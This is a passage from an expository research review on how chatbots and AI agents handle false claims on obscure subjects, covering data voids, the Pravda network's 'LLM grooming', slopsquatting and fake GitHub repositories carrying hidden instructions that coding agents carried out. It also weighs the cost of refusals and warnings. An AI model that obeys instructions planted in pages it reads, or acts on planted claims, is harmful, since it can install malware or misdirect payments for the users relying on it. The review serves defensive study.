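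Neither study compared the same subject with and without a data void. Guerra and colleagues explain that this is difficult because success varied a great deal between subjects even within data voids, so comparing an obscure subject with a well-covered one would mix the effect of the void with the effect of the subject. Publishing falsehoods about a well-covered subject such as vaccines could also harm people.

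Researchers could avoid the risk to the public by using a simulated search engine. They could keep the question and the false page the same, and vary how many accurate pages the search returned with it. They could also vary what the model knew by repeating the test on two similar models, one trained before an event and one after it. The results would show whether knowing about the event protects a model when the search returns only the false page, and whether accurate pages protect a model that knows nothing about the event.

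### False stories that fact-checkers had already answered

State propaganda offers a contrast, because journalists and fact-checkers often publish replies to it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the US broadcaster ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked six popular chatbots with web access whether the event had happened, and also asked a question that assumed it had.

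For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by correcting the claim, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter therefore includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. In one of these, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

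The stories were at most about seven months old, so the models had probably learned little or nothing about them in training. If so, the result suggests that a model can often reject a false claim about an unfamiliar event when a search finds reliable pages. But the models may also have recognised the type of story. Gemini described the monastery claim as part of a Russian disinformation campaign, and it would have learned about many earlier campaigns in training.

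NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a specialist in digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers found that a model's answers may improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter its training data.

#### Chatbots compared with search results

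The experiment also tested the worry that a written answer hides weak sources. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the false story. Search engines failed to challenge the stories more often than chatbots did. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, which a user given only a list of links would have had to work out.

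The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed more often than they succeeded. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal searches and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context and links.

Links don't always let a reader check an answer, either. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

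The language of a question can affect the answer, as it did with the Taiwanese petition. The experiment with NPR used only English, but in a separate test NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and repeated its claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site in a network of fake news outlets. A question in another language may reach a different set of pages, so a subject could be well covered in one language and have almost no coverage in another. These results don't isolate the effect of coverage, though, because the tests were different and the language can also change how a model answers.

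#### When chatbots stopped declining

According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that the share of chatbot answers about news that contained false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. In 2024, most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics, and did not answer when they lacked the information. By 2025, they answered every question in the test, and many had added web search.

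It is unclear how much of the rise from 18% to 35% came from search, since the chatbots had also become more willing to answer. These figures also can't be compared directly with the three-quarters of stories that chatbots debunked in 2026, because the two tests used different questions and chatbots.

### Does the Pravda network work through volume or through voids?

The Pravda network is a large group of Kremlin-linked websites that copy and translate pro-Kremlin stories. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reports that the network has published as many as 23,000 articles a day, up from about 6,000 in 2024. Some researchers think the articles are meant more for AI systems than for human readers. They call the tactic *LLM grooming*, which means flooding the web with false claims so that they enter a model's training data or search results.

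In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers (described in Lawfare). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, pointing out that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had identified it as disinformation.

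In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked 13 questions repeatedly from locations in Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers that referred to a Pravda site |
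| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widely reported claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues found that Pravda sites turned up in chatbot answers only for narrow claims that reliable outlets had seldom covered. They argue that if grooming worked, the sites would turn up in answers to every type of question. They conclude that the chatbots referred to these sites because they found little else, and that the main risk may be gaps in reliable information.

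The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Only three questions were about widely reported claims. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 references to Pravda sites and Grok-2 produced the other six, so the pattern mostly reflects one chatbot's behavior.

Data voids also explain why chatbots referred to Pravda sites better than they explain why chatbots gave false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never referred to a Pravda site. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from other unreliable pages or from training data, or the chatbots could have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think the last is unlikely, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none made up web addresses, but they don't rule it out.

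#### How volume could fill voids

An article in Riddle argues that the findings on data voids are compatible with NewsGuard's, since disinformation is likely to do well on obscure subjects until they attract attention. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will sometimes be the only source for a minor claim, whether or not anyone planned it. On this view, the network's volume produces the false pages, and chatbots use them where competing pages are lacking. The absence of Pravda sites from answers about well-known claims would then show that the network had not displaced reliable coverage, at least on those three questions.

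Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does so deliberately, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. They argue that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate much more on obscure claims.

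There is little direct evidence on how much difference it makes to publish more articles. Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on each of six invented subjects. The subject with 20 articles received 128 citations in total, about five times the 24 for the subject with one. But each subject had a different number of articles, and the results for individual services were uneven, so some of the increase may come from the subjects themselves. All six were also data voids, so the experiment can't show whether publishing more articles would overcome reliable coverage.

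A more recent campaign would be a good case for studying whether competing pages matter more than volume. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts an August 2026 *Guardian* report about an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The website of a supposed US think tank published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, over nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm through subcontracts. The web already contains an enormous amount about Israel, so if competing pages matter more, the reports should have had little effect on answers to general questions about the country. They could still have shaped answers to narrow questions that no one else had addressed.

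## How does the risk change when agents act on what they read?

An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools to search the web, open files, run commands or make payments. If a chatbot accepts a false claim, the user gets a wrong answer but may still question it. An agent that accepts a false claim may act on it, for example by installing software or paying a supplier, before anyone reads what it did.

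Agents also spend much of their time on subjects that models know least about, such as a company's internal code or a small supplier described only on its own web page. If software has changed since a model's training ended, the commands the model learned may no longer work. Even an agent's tools can be new to it, since it learns what each one does from a short description by the tool's maker. However, the agent usually has some related knowledge. A model that has never encountered a firm's code may still know the programming language well.

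### Choosing an unfamiliar package

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to extract the tables from a folder of PDF invoices. Instead of writing such code from scratch, programmers usually install a *package*, a bundle of code that someone published on a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). The table shows the agent's steps from its search to the finished project.

| Step | How a false claim could enter | What could catch it |
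| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a candidate | The model invents a name, or a search returns a planted recommendation | Official documentation or several independent sources |
| Look it up on the registry | An unrelated package has that name | Its purpose, author and release history |
| Read its description | The publisher wrote the description and can claim anything | The code itself, or reports from users |
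| Install it | An earlier false claim takes effect, and a malicious package can run its code | An isolated test machine, a security scan or a person's approval |
| Use it | The package returns wrong results | A test on invoices with known totals |
| Record it in the project | Other people and agents copy the choice | A review of newly added packages |

Checking that a package exists, as users are commonly advised to do, doesn't always catch a wrong recommendation. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives an example. A model may recommend tabula for reading PDF tables when the user needs tabula-py. PyPI does have a package called tabula, but it only formats text tables, and its last release was in 2012.

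Such cases may be common. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran 300 coding prompts and looked for invented package names in the answers. Half of the names they flagged already belonged to low-quality packages that resembled well-known projects, so checking whether the package existed would not have caught them. They identified these lookalikes with a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry details, so the figure depends on the classifier's accuracy.

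Official documentation can be wrong too. Many companies now publish files called llms.txt, which describe their websites and products for AI agents. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes researchers who registered a package name that such documentation mentioned but nobody owned. In less than an hour, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server. The researchers found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. A model could know a lot about the companies behind these websites and still not know that the package name was wrong.

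### Package names that models invent

*Slopsquatting* means registering a package name that AI models tend to invent, so that people or agents who follow a model's advice install the wrong code. In the experiments described so far, somebody gave a model a false text, whereas in slopsquatting the model's own wrong guess determines what it reads or installs.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models mention software packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0% across almost 200,000 responses. The open model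 in this group did about as well as the commercial ones, but the best model was no better than the best one from 2024.

The models invented names more often for questions that another language model had written (4.8–5.4% of mentions) than for questions from the programming site Stack Overflow (2.3–3.1%). Churilov suggests that the model-written questions were less like the models' training text. This fits the idea that models invent more where they know less, but Churilov did not measure how familiar the models were with each subject.

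Few of these names have led to attacks so far. Churilov's list of the 104 names that all five models invented became public by accident in April 2026. By November, people had registered one of those names and 24 of 2,178 other invented names that had stayed private. That is about 1% of each group, so publishing the list had no detectable effect, although the study could have missed a moderate one. At least one of the registered packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. In most cases, though, a user who tries to install an invented package only gets an error message.

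An invented name can also spread without an attacker. A model apparently made up the package name react-codeshift by combining two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written *skills*, which are instruction files for agents. By the time Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered it in January 2026, it had reached 237 code repositories, and agents were trying to install the package every day, according to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*. An agent checking whether the package was real could have found hundreds of projects that used the name, even though they probably all copied one mistake.

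### Old projects and new ones

The clearest evidence on familiarity comes from a similar task. Programmers often ask an agent to copy a project from the code-sharing site GitHub and give only the project's name. The address also includes the owner's name, which the agent has to supply. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 times each for the command to copy 15 projects, five from 2013–2018 and ten from 2025.

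Without tools, the models got the address wrong 0.9% of the time for the old projects and 92.4% of the time for the recent ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model named an owner that did not exist on GitHub, so a stranger could have registered that name.

The old projects were also far more popular, so age alone may not explain the difference. But the models gave correct addresses only for projects that existed before their training data ended, which suggests that exposure in training mattered. These results show that unfamiliarity makes a model more likely to go to the wrong source, but not that it then trusts that source more.

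Searching the web removed most of the errors. In Cursor CLI, a coding tool, the agent gave the right address in 93% of runs when it searched first and in 1% when it did not. But it did not reliably search when it needed to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when told to "clone" a recent project, but usually did when asked to print the command for cloning one. Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse. The models had equally little knowledge in both cases, so the wording of the request seems to have determined whether they searched.

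Search also failed when several projects shared a name. For a project called antigravity-manager, Gemini searched in every run after the "clone" request but still gave a wrong address in 55% of them.

### Known and unknown sellers

A shopping agent has to judge sellers' claims about themselves. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the ratings, prices and ingredients were the same, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, so unfamiliarity counted against the invented brands.

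That preference was easy to overcome. When an invented brand had clearly better ratings and other details than the real one, the models chose it about 97% of the time. Chu and Hou then made the details equal again, but added fabricated evidence, such as a clinical trial, to the invented brand's description. The models now chose the invented brand in 73% of comparisons, up from about 4%. The rate was 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69% for GPT-4o-mini and 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the claims were more extravagant, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 93% of the time, but Claude did so only 9% of the time.

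Chu and Hou's result shows that a false claim can outweigh a familiar name. They never made the same claim for the real brand, so the result doesn't show that models accept such a claim more readily about an unknown one. When all nine invented brands used fabricated evidence, the models went back to recommending the real brand 94% of the time. The models seem to have used its name to break a tie between descriptions.

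In a test with other products, an invented brand with a small, openly stated advantage in ratings beat the battery maker Duracell 67% of the time and the cable maker Anker 43% of the time. Chu and Hou think the models may know more about Anker, but comparing two brands that sell different products provides weak evidence for this.

Models do not always favour famous brands. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often left out large, established brands when asked for recommendations in a category. Some of those brands appeared when the question described the customer's needs, so the models knew about them. The complete preference for real brands in Chu and Hou's first test may therefore depend on the models having no other basis for choosing.

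*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft project, tested agents in a simulated market, where they searched for restaurants and contractors on customers' behalf, exchanged messages with the businesses and paid them. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented customer reviews or hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable to several.

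Every business in this market was invented, so no model knew anything about the sellers. The models still differed widely in how well they resisted the sellers' claims, which shows that an agent can resist such claims without knowing the seller. The task may have made this easier, because each customer wanted particular items and amenities at a low price, and an award was irrelevant to that. In Chu and Hou's test, by contrast, only the false evidence distinguished the products.

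The agents in the simulated market were also bad at comparing offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer in 60–100% of cases. Having several sellers to choose from does little to protect an agent that takes the first acceptable offer.

### Thirty chances to be wrong

Even a small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent has a probability *p* of adopting a false claim at each of *n* independent lookups, the chance that it adopts at least one is

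1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each lookup has a 2% risk of misleading an agent, the chance that at least one of 30 lookups misleads it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. These figures are invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on assuming that the risks are independent.

| Thirty lookups with a 2% risk | Chance of at least one false claim |
| --- | --- |
| All independent | 45% |
| Six lookups from each of five sources, with each source entirely right or wrong | 10% |
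| All from one source, entirely right or wrong | 2% |
| Independent, with a check that catches half of false claims | 26% |
| Independent, with a check that catches nine in ten | 6% |

When lookups share a source, an error is less likely but more damaging. If all 30 lookups depend on one bad page, all 30 are wrong. The average number of wrong lookups is 0.6 in each of the first three rows.

Memory makes errors last longer. Suppose the agent saves every claim it adopts and uses its saved notes at every later step. The chance of adopting at least one false claim is still 45%, but the agent would have a false claim in its notes for almost eight of the 30 steps on average. If other agents share those notes, the claim can outlast the task. The earlier study of shared agent memory found that models almost always repeat a false entry when they have no other source.

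The risk may also be concentrated in a few unfamiliar lookups. Suppose five of the 30 carry a 10% risk and the other 25 carry a 0.4% risk, which gives the same 2% average. The chance of at least one false claim is then 47%. A check that catches nine in ten false claims, applied only to those five lookups, would reduce it to 14%. A good familiarity flag could identify which lookups to check, but existing flags miss many of the cases where models are steered.

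In tests with hidden instructions, repeated attempts can be far from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some situations were much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on those added little.

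### False facts and hidden instructions

A false fact and an indirect prompt injection can appear on the same page. For example, a package's description might contain a false claim that the package is the official successor to an older one, along with a hidden order to run a script. The model can check the claim against other evidence, but it can't check the order that way.

Thin knowledge can lead an agent to a page with hidden instructions. Spira and colleagues set up a fake version of one recent project at an address that models often invent, and put test instructions in it. Six coding assistants fetched the fake project in 35–100% of runs. When they fetched it, they carried out the instructions 35–100% of the time, depending on the assistant and the instructions.

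No published study seems to have tested whether unfamiliarity also makes models more likely to obey hidden instructions. Every run in that test concerned the same unfamiliar project, so there was no familiar project for comparison. An effect is plausible because installation guides are full of legitimate commands, and an agent that knows a project might notice a step that doesn't belong. But an agent that never follows instructions from web pages would be equally safe on any subject. Researchers could test this by putting the same hidden instruction in the documentation of famous and obscure projects and making sure the agent reads both.

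Resistance to hidden instructions has improved a lot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists such attacks better than Sonnet 4.6.

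Developers are hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 did not show how attack success rates changed over repeated attempts, and that Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than earlier models without giving absolute rates. These tests also measure only whether an agent follows a hidden command. A model that ignores all of those commands might still accept a supplier's false claim to hold a safety certificate.

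### What an agent can check for itself

In some ways, agents are better placed than chatbots to resist false claims. If a company's notes contain a mistake about how a piece of internal code works, an agent can run the code and find out, even if the model learned nothing about that code in training. An agent can also ask a person, which is especially useful on private subjects, where a colleague may know the answer even though no public source does.

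These checks work better for some claims than others. Running a package on sample invoices can show that it extracts the tables, but not that it does nothing else. No quick test can show whether a supplier is insured. Asking a person about all 30 lookups would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, and the person may know no more about an obscure package than the agent does.

Stronger models may know more and check more often. In Spira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 knew the owner of one recent project that the five other models always got wrong. In Cursor CLI, it searched in 73% of runs on recent projects, compared with 31% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5, and all of its usable answers were correct. Agents released since then may search more reliably. But people will keep starting projects and companies after a model's training ends, and on those subjects a stronger model can do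 better only by checking more carefully.

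## What protects a model where it knows little, and at what cost?

A model that ignores its context will repeat stale facts, so researchers have tried to make models follow what they read. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 read that Elon Musk was the chief executive of Twitter and still answered "Jack Dorsey". The researchers corrected most such errors by changing the prompt. They presented the passage as a statement by a man called Bob, asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", and added worked examples whose answers came from altered passages. On questions GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, its memorisation ratio fell from 35.2% to 3.0%.

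The passages in that test were false. One said Bosco had headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, when Lady Gaga actually did, and "Bosco" counted as the right answer. The score therefore measures both how well a model accepts a correction and how readily it repeats a falsehood. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the context was reliable.

Training can have the same effect. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 altered passages for teaching models to prefer the context to their memory. In Li and colleagues' test of false scientific rules, described earlier, two existing ways of training models to learn from examples in a prompt lowered the rate of real answers by up to 15 percentage points. Training can also make a model rely too much on memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model mainly on facts it already knows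 teaches it to ignore the evidence supplied.

A model that relies on its memory resists corrections as well as false claims, and it has nothing to rely on when it never learned the subject. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested both problems by showing models three identical news reports of a claim, each from a different invented outlet, and asking whether the claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted it.

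| Model | False claim about a known fact | Genuine update to a known fact | False claim about an invented person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi4 | 24% | 20% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 39% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 11% | 76% |

Knowledge protected the models against most of the lies, but it also made them reject most of the updates. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

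### Restoring trust in memory

Some methods try to decide case by case whether to trust the text. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) propose one in *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the text, then adjusts the normal ones:

p(final) ∝ p(normal) × [ p(text) / p(memory) ]^λ

The method moves the answer toward the text when λ is positive and toward memory when it is negative. On three sets of questions with misleading texts, Qwen2.5-14B answered 82% correctly from memory but only 30% after reading the text, even though the prompt warned that the text might mislead. The method raised accuracy after reading from 30% to 74%, but on questions with accurate texts it lowered accuracy from 86% to 81%.

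That is a good trade, but it depends on the model knowing the answer. When the user asks for the truth, the method favors memory unless the model is more than about 2.3 times as confident with the text as without it. Confidence here is measured on a scale based on how concentrated the model's predictions are. If the model knows nothing about a subject, its predictions from memory will often be spread over many words, so the formula will push it toward the text.

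Li and colleagues trained models to judge whether a rule applied to a question, using matched examples in which it did or did not. The training raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points when the rule was valid and 9.2 points when it was misleading. But the prompts contained clues when a rule did not apply, and a planted page about an obscure supplier is unlikely to contain any.

### Why counting sources fails

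If the model can't check a claim from memory, a natural safeguard is to require a second source, but this works only if the sources are independent. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one document raised the probability of a false answer from 1% to 17%. A second, independent document of the same strength would raise it to 80%, but a copy of the first should leave it at 17%.

Models often treat copies of a report as confirmation of it. Metales and colleagues compared one report about an invented person with three identical reports, then added a note saying all three were reprints of one story. The table shows how often models accepted the false claims.

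| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to follow the note consistently, and it then rejected nearly all the true claims as well.

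Removing copied reports before the model reads them works better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points, compared with 10 points for Llama.

An author can evade this by rewording. A detector that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions rewritten by three AI models. The researchers therefore added a test of whether a later report names any people, places or organisations missing from the earlier one. This test caught most of the rewrites, but it recognised only 17% of real-world articles derived from a shared source. When the rewrites also contained invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the lies. The researchers say that separate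 outlets coordinating on a lie without copying one another remain an unsolved problem.

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method can determine in general, from the reports alone, how much confidence a set of reports deserves. Three analysts might separately study a firm's accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers, and all predict that it will default. Three others might make the same prediction, with equally varied arguments, after reading one credit-rating report. The two sets of reports could be identical and still deserve different levels of confidence.

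When reports share a source, one way to discount them is to treat *m* reports as

m / [ 1 + ρ(m − 1) ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.7, then 32 reports are worth only about 1.4. If one author invented the claim in all of them, ρ is close to 1 and they are worth one. The difficulty is that a model reading the pages does not know ρ. In Bara's experiment, a method that treated reports as independent gave ranges that contained the true value 94% of the time with one report. With 32 reports from the same source, the figure was 26%.

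*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an AI evaluator must trace every cited page to its original evidence and find at least two separate origins. This should catch ordinary reprints, but a dishonest author could still attribute one page to an invented survey and another to an invented laboratory test.

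Requiring two independent sources works worst for subjects with only one honest source. A village school may be the only publisher of its headteacher's name, and it cannot create an independent second source. Someone spreading a false name can easily create several that look independent. The marketing firm that Liu and colleagues hired, for example, spread its posts over five platforms. The rule can therefore exclude the school's page and admit the false ones.

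False pages can also discourage agents from looking for better evidence. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of AI research agents, the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 when the results included a direct false claim. Encouraging the agent to keep checking helped, but false pages could still mislead it on most of the tasks it otherwise answered correctly.

### Weighing who published a claim, and when

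A system can give more weight to some sources than others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 open models do this without special training. They gave the models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

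Repeating a claim from a single social media user reversed the preference for government sources. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences.

Even a consistent ranking of sources depends on accurate source labels. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh a statement differently depending on its claimed source, even if nothing confirms that the source made it. Labeling a source as weak doesn't protect much either. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 deferred to a false claim 84% of the time when it appeared in a trade publication and 54% of the time when it came from a tentative, anonymous forum post.

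Asking the model itself to rate documents has achieved little so far. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), this step raised a model's score on a truthfulness test from 85.03 to 85.19.

Checking a document for internal consistency requires no knowledge of its subject, so it would be especially useful when the subject is obscure. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 customers. The models nearly always spotted that flaw when they reviewed the claim alone, but in the discussion they gave the impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones.

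A checklist naming the exact flaws reduced some models' reliance on the impossible statistics, but often reduced their reliance on valid ones too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That description seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure completely. However, writing such a checklist requires knowing the flaws in advance.

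The newest page is often the best source on a fact that has changed, but planted pages are usually new too, and false details about breaking news were especially effective in the tests by Guerra and colleagues. A long record is harder to fake. If a school's website has named the same headteacher for three years, a week-old page naming someone else should be checked. The dates should come from a web archive or a public register, since an author can put any date on a page.

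### Warning the user or declining to answer

A warning lets the user keep the answer and judge the risk. In the planted-content tests, only about a quarter of the answers that used a planted page expressed any doubt. A specific warning, such as "The only source for this is the supplier's own website", would also tell the user what to check. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses a similar approach. When it classifies the retrieved pages as polluted, it withholds them and prompts the model to express uncertainty and explain what would be needed to verify an answer.

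But such warnings would appear on a large share of answers about obscure subjects, and since most of those answers would be correct, users might learn to ignore the warnings. A system that counts pages instead of tracing their origins would also drop the warning once someone published a second false page.

Declining to answer is safer, but models are better at noticing missing evidence than false evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to decline if the passages did not contain enough information. The models answered at most 1% of the time when the answer was missing, but 41.6% of the time when one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer. The altered passage did contain enough information, so the instruction did not tell them to decline.

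Setiawan then added a check that compared the model's answer with the one it would have given from memory, and had the model decline if the two conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also cut the share answered when the evidence was good from 79.3% to 33.4%. The models' poor memories are one likely reason. Without passages, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading test, so a wrong memory would often have conflicted with a correct passage and made the model decline.

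The check did almost nothing when a model had no answer in memory. On one set of questions, Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the time when it was given no passages, so the check usually had nothing to compare. The rate of answers to misleading questions barely changed, from 13.6% to 13.0%. On another set, Llama 3.1 more often had an answer of its own, and the rate fell from 74.3% to 10.4%.

Confidence is also a poor trigger for declining to answer, because a false text can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, as *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found. A familiarity probe avoids this problem if it is applied to the question before the model receives any accompanying text. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* tested a familiarity probe, though not with false texts. The probe predicted errors about as well as other signals available before the model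 answers, but generally less well than methods that examined the finished answer.

Developers can train models to decline when they lack enough evidence, but *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. If the examples with enough evidence use different questions from those without it, a model may learn to tell the two sets of questions apart instead of judging the evidence. Some models ended up very good at answering and very bad at declining, or the reverse. Training on each question both with and without enough evidence usually worked better.

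Giving the model a middle option can help. When Metales and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "Unsure", it chose that answer for every false claim about an invented person that came with the one-source note. "Unsure" is a better answer than "False" when the only evidence is one report that might be true.

### When is it worth refusing?

Suppose that 98% of pages on obscure subjects are accurate and that a model repeats whatever it reads. Refusing 1,000 questions on such subjects avoids 20 bad answers but loses 980 good ones, or 49 good answers for each bad one avoided. If a good answer is worth *v* and a bad one costs *L*, the average value of answering is

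0.98v − 0.02L

Refusing everything is justified only if this is negative, which requires the loss from an error (*L*) to be more than 49 times the value of a good answer (*v*).

The same flag should then lead to different responses. Suppose a correct trivia answer is worth 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, while a company paying a new supplier gains $100 if it uses the right bank details and loses $10,000 if it uses false ones. Having a person check an answer costs $15, and the checker catches nine in ten false answers and never rejects a true one.

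| Response to 1,000 flagged questions | Trivia | Supplier payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept every answer | $96 gain | $102,000 loss |
| Refuse every answer | $0 | $0 |
| Have a person check every answer | $14,902 loss | $63,000 gain |

For trivia, the system should answer and name its source. For payments, an error costs 100 times as much as a good answer is worth, so refusing is better than accepting everything, and sending the questions to a person is better still. That person needs evidence the model didn't have. Calling the supplier on a number from a signed contract could expose false bank details, whereas rereading the same web page would add little.

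The 98% figure is invented, and the real one would vary by subject, since fraudsters have more reason to plant false bank details than false trivia. If only 90% of the pages were accurate, refusing would be justified once a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as a right answer did good.

### Who pays for caution?

This calculation includes only the user's losses, but a refusal also affects the subject of the question, such as an honest supplier that loses an order because no other website mentions it. A rule that requires several sources favours firms that journalists and reviewers already write about, and a preference for popular publishers adds to their advantage.

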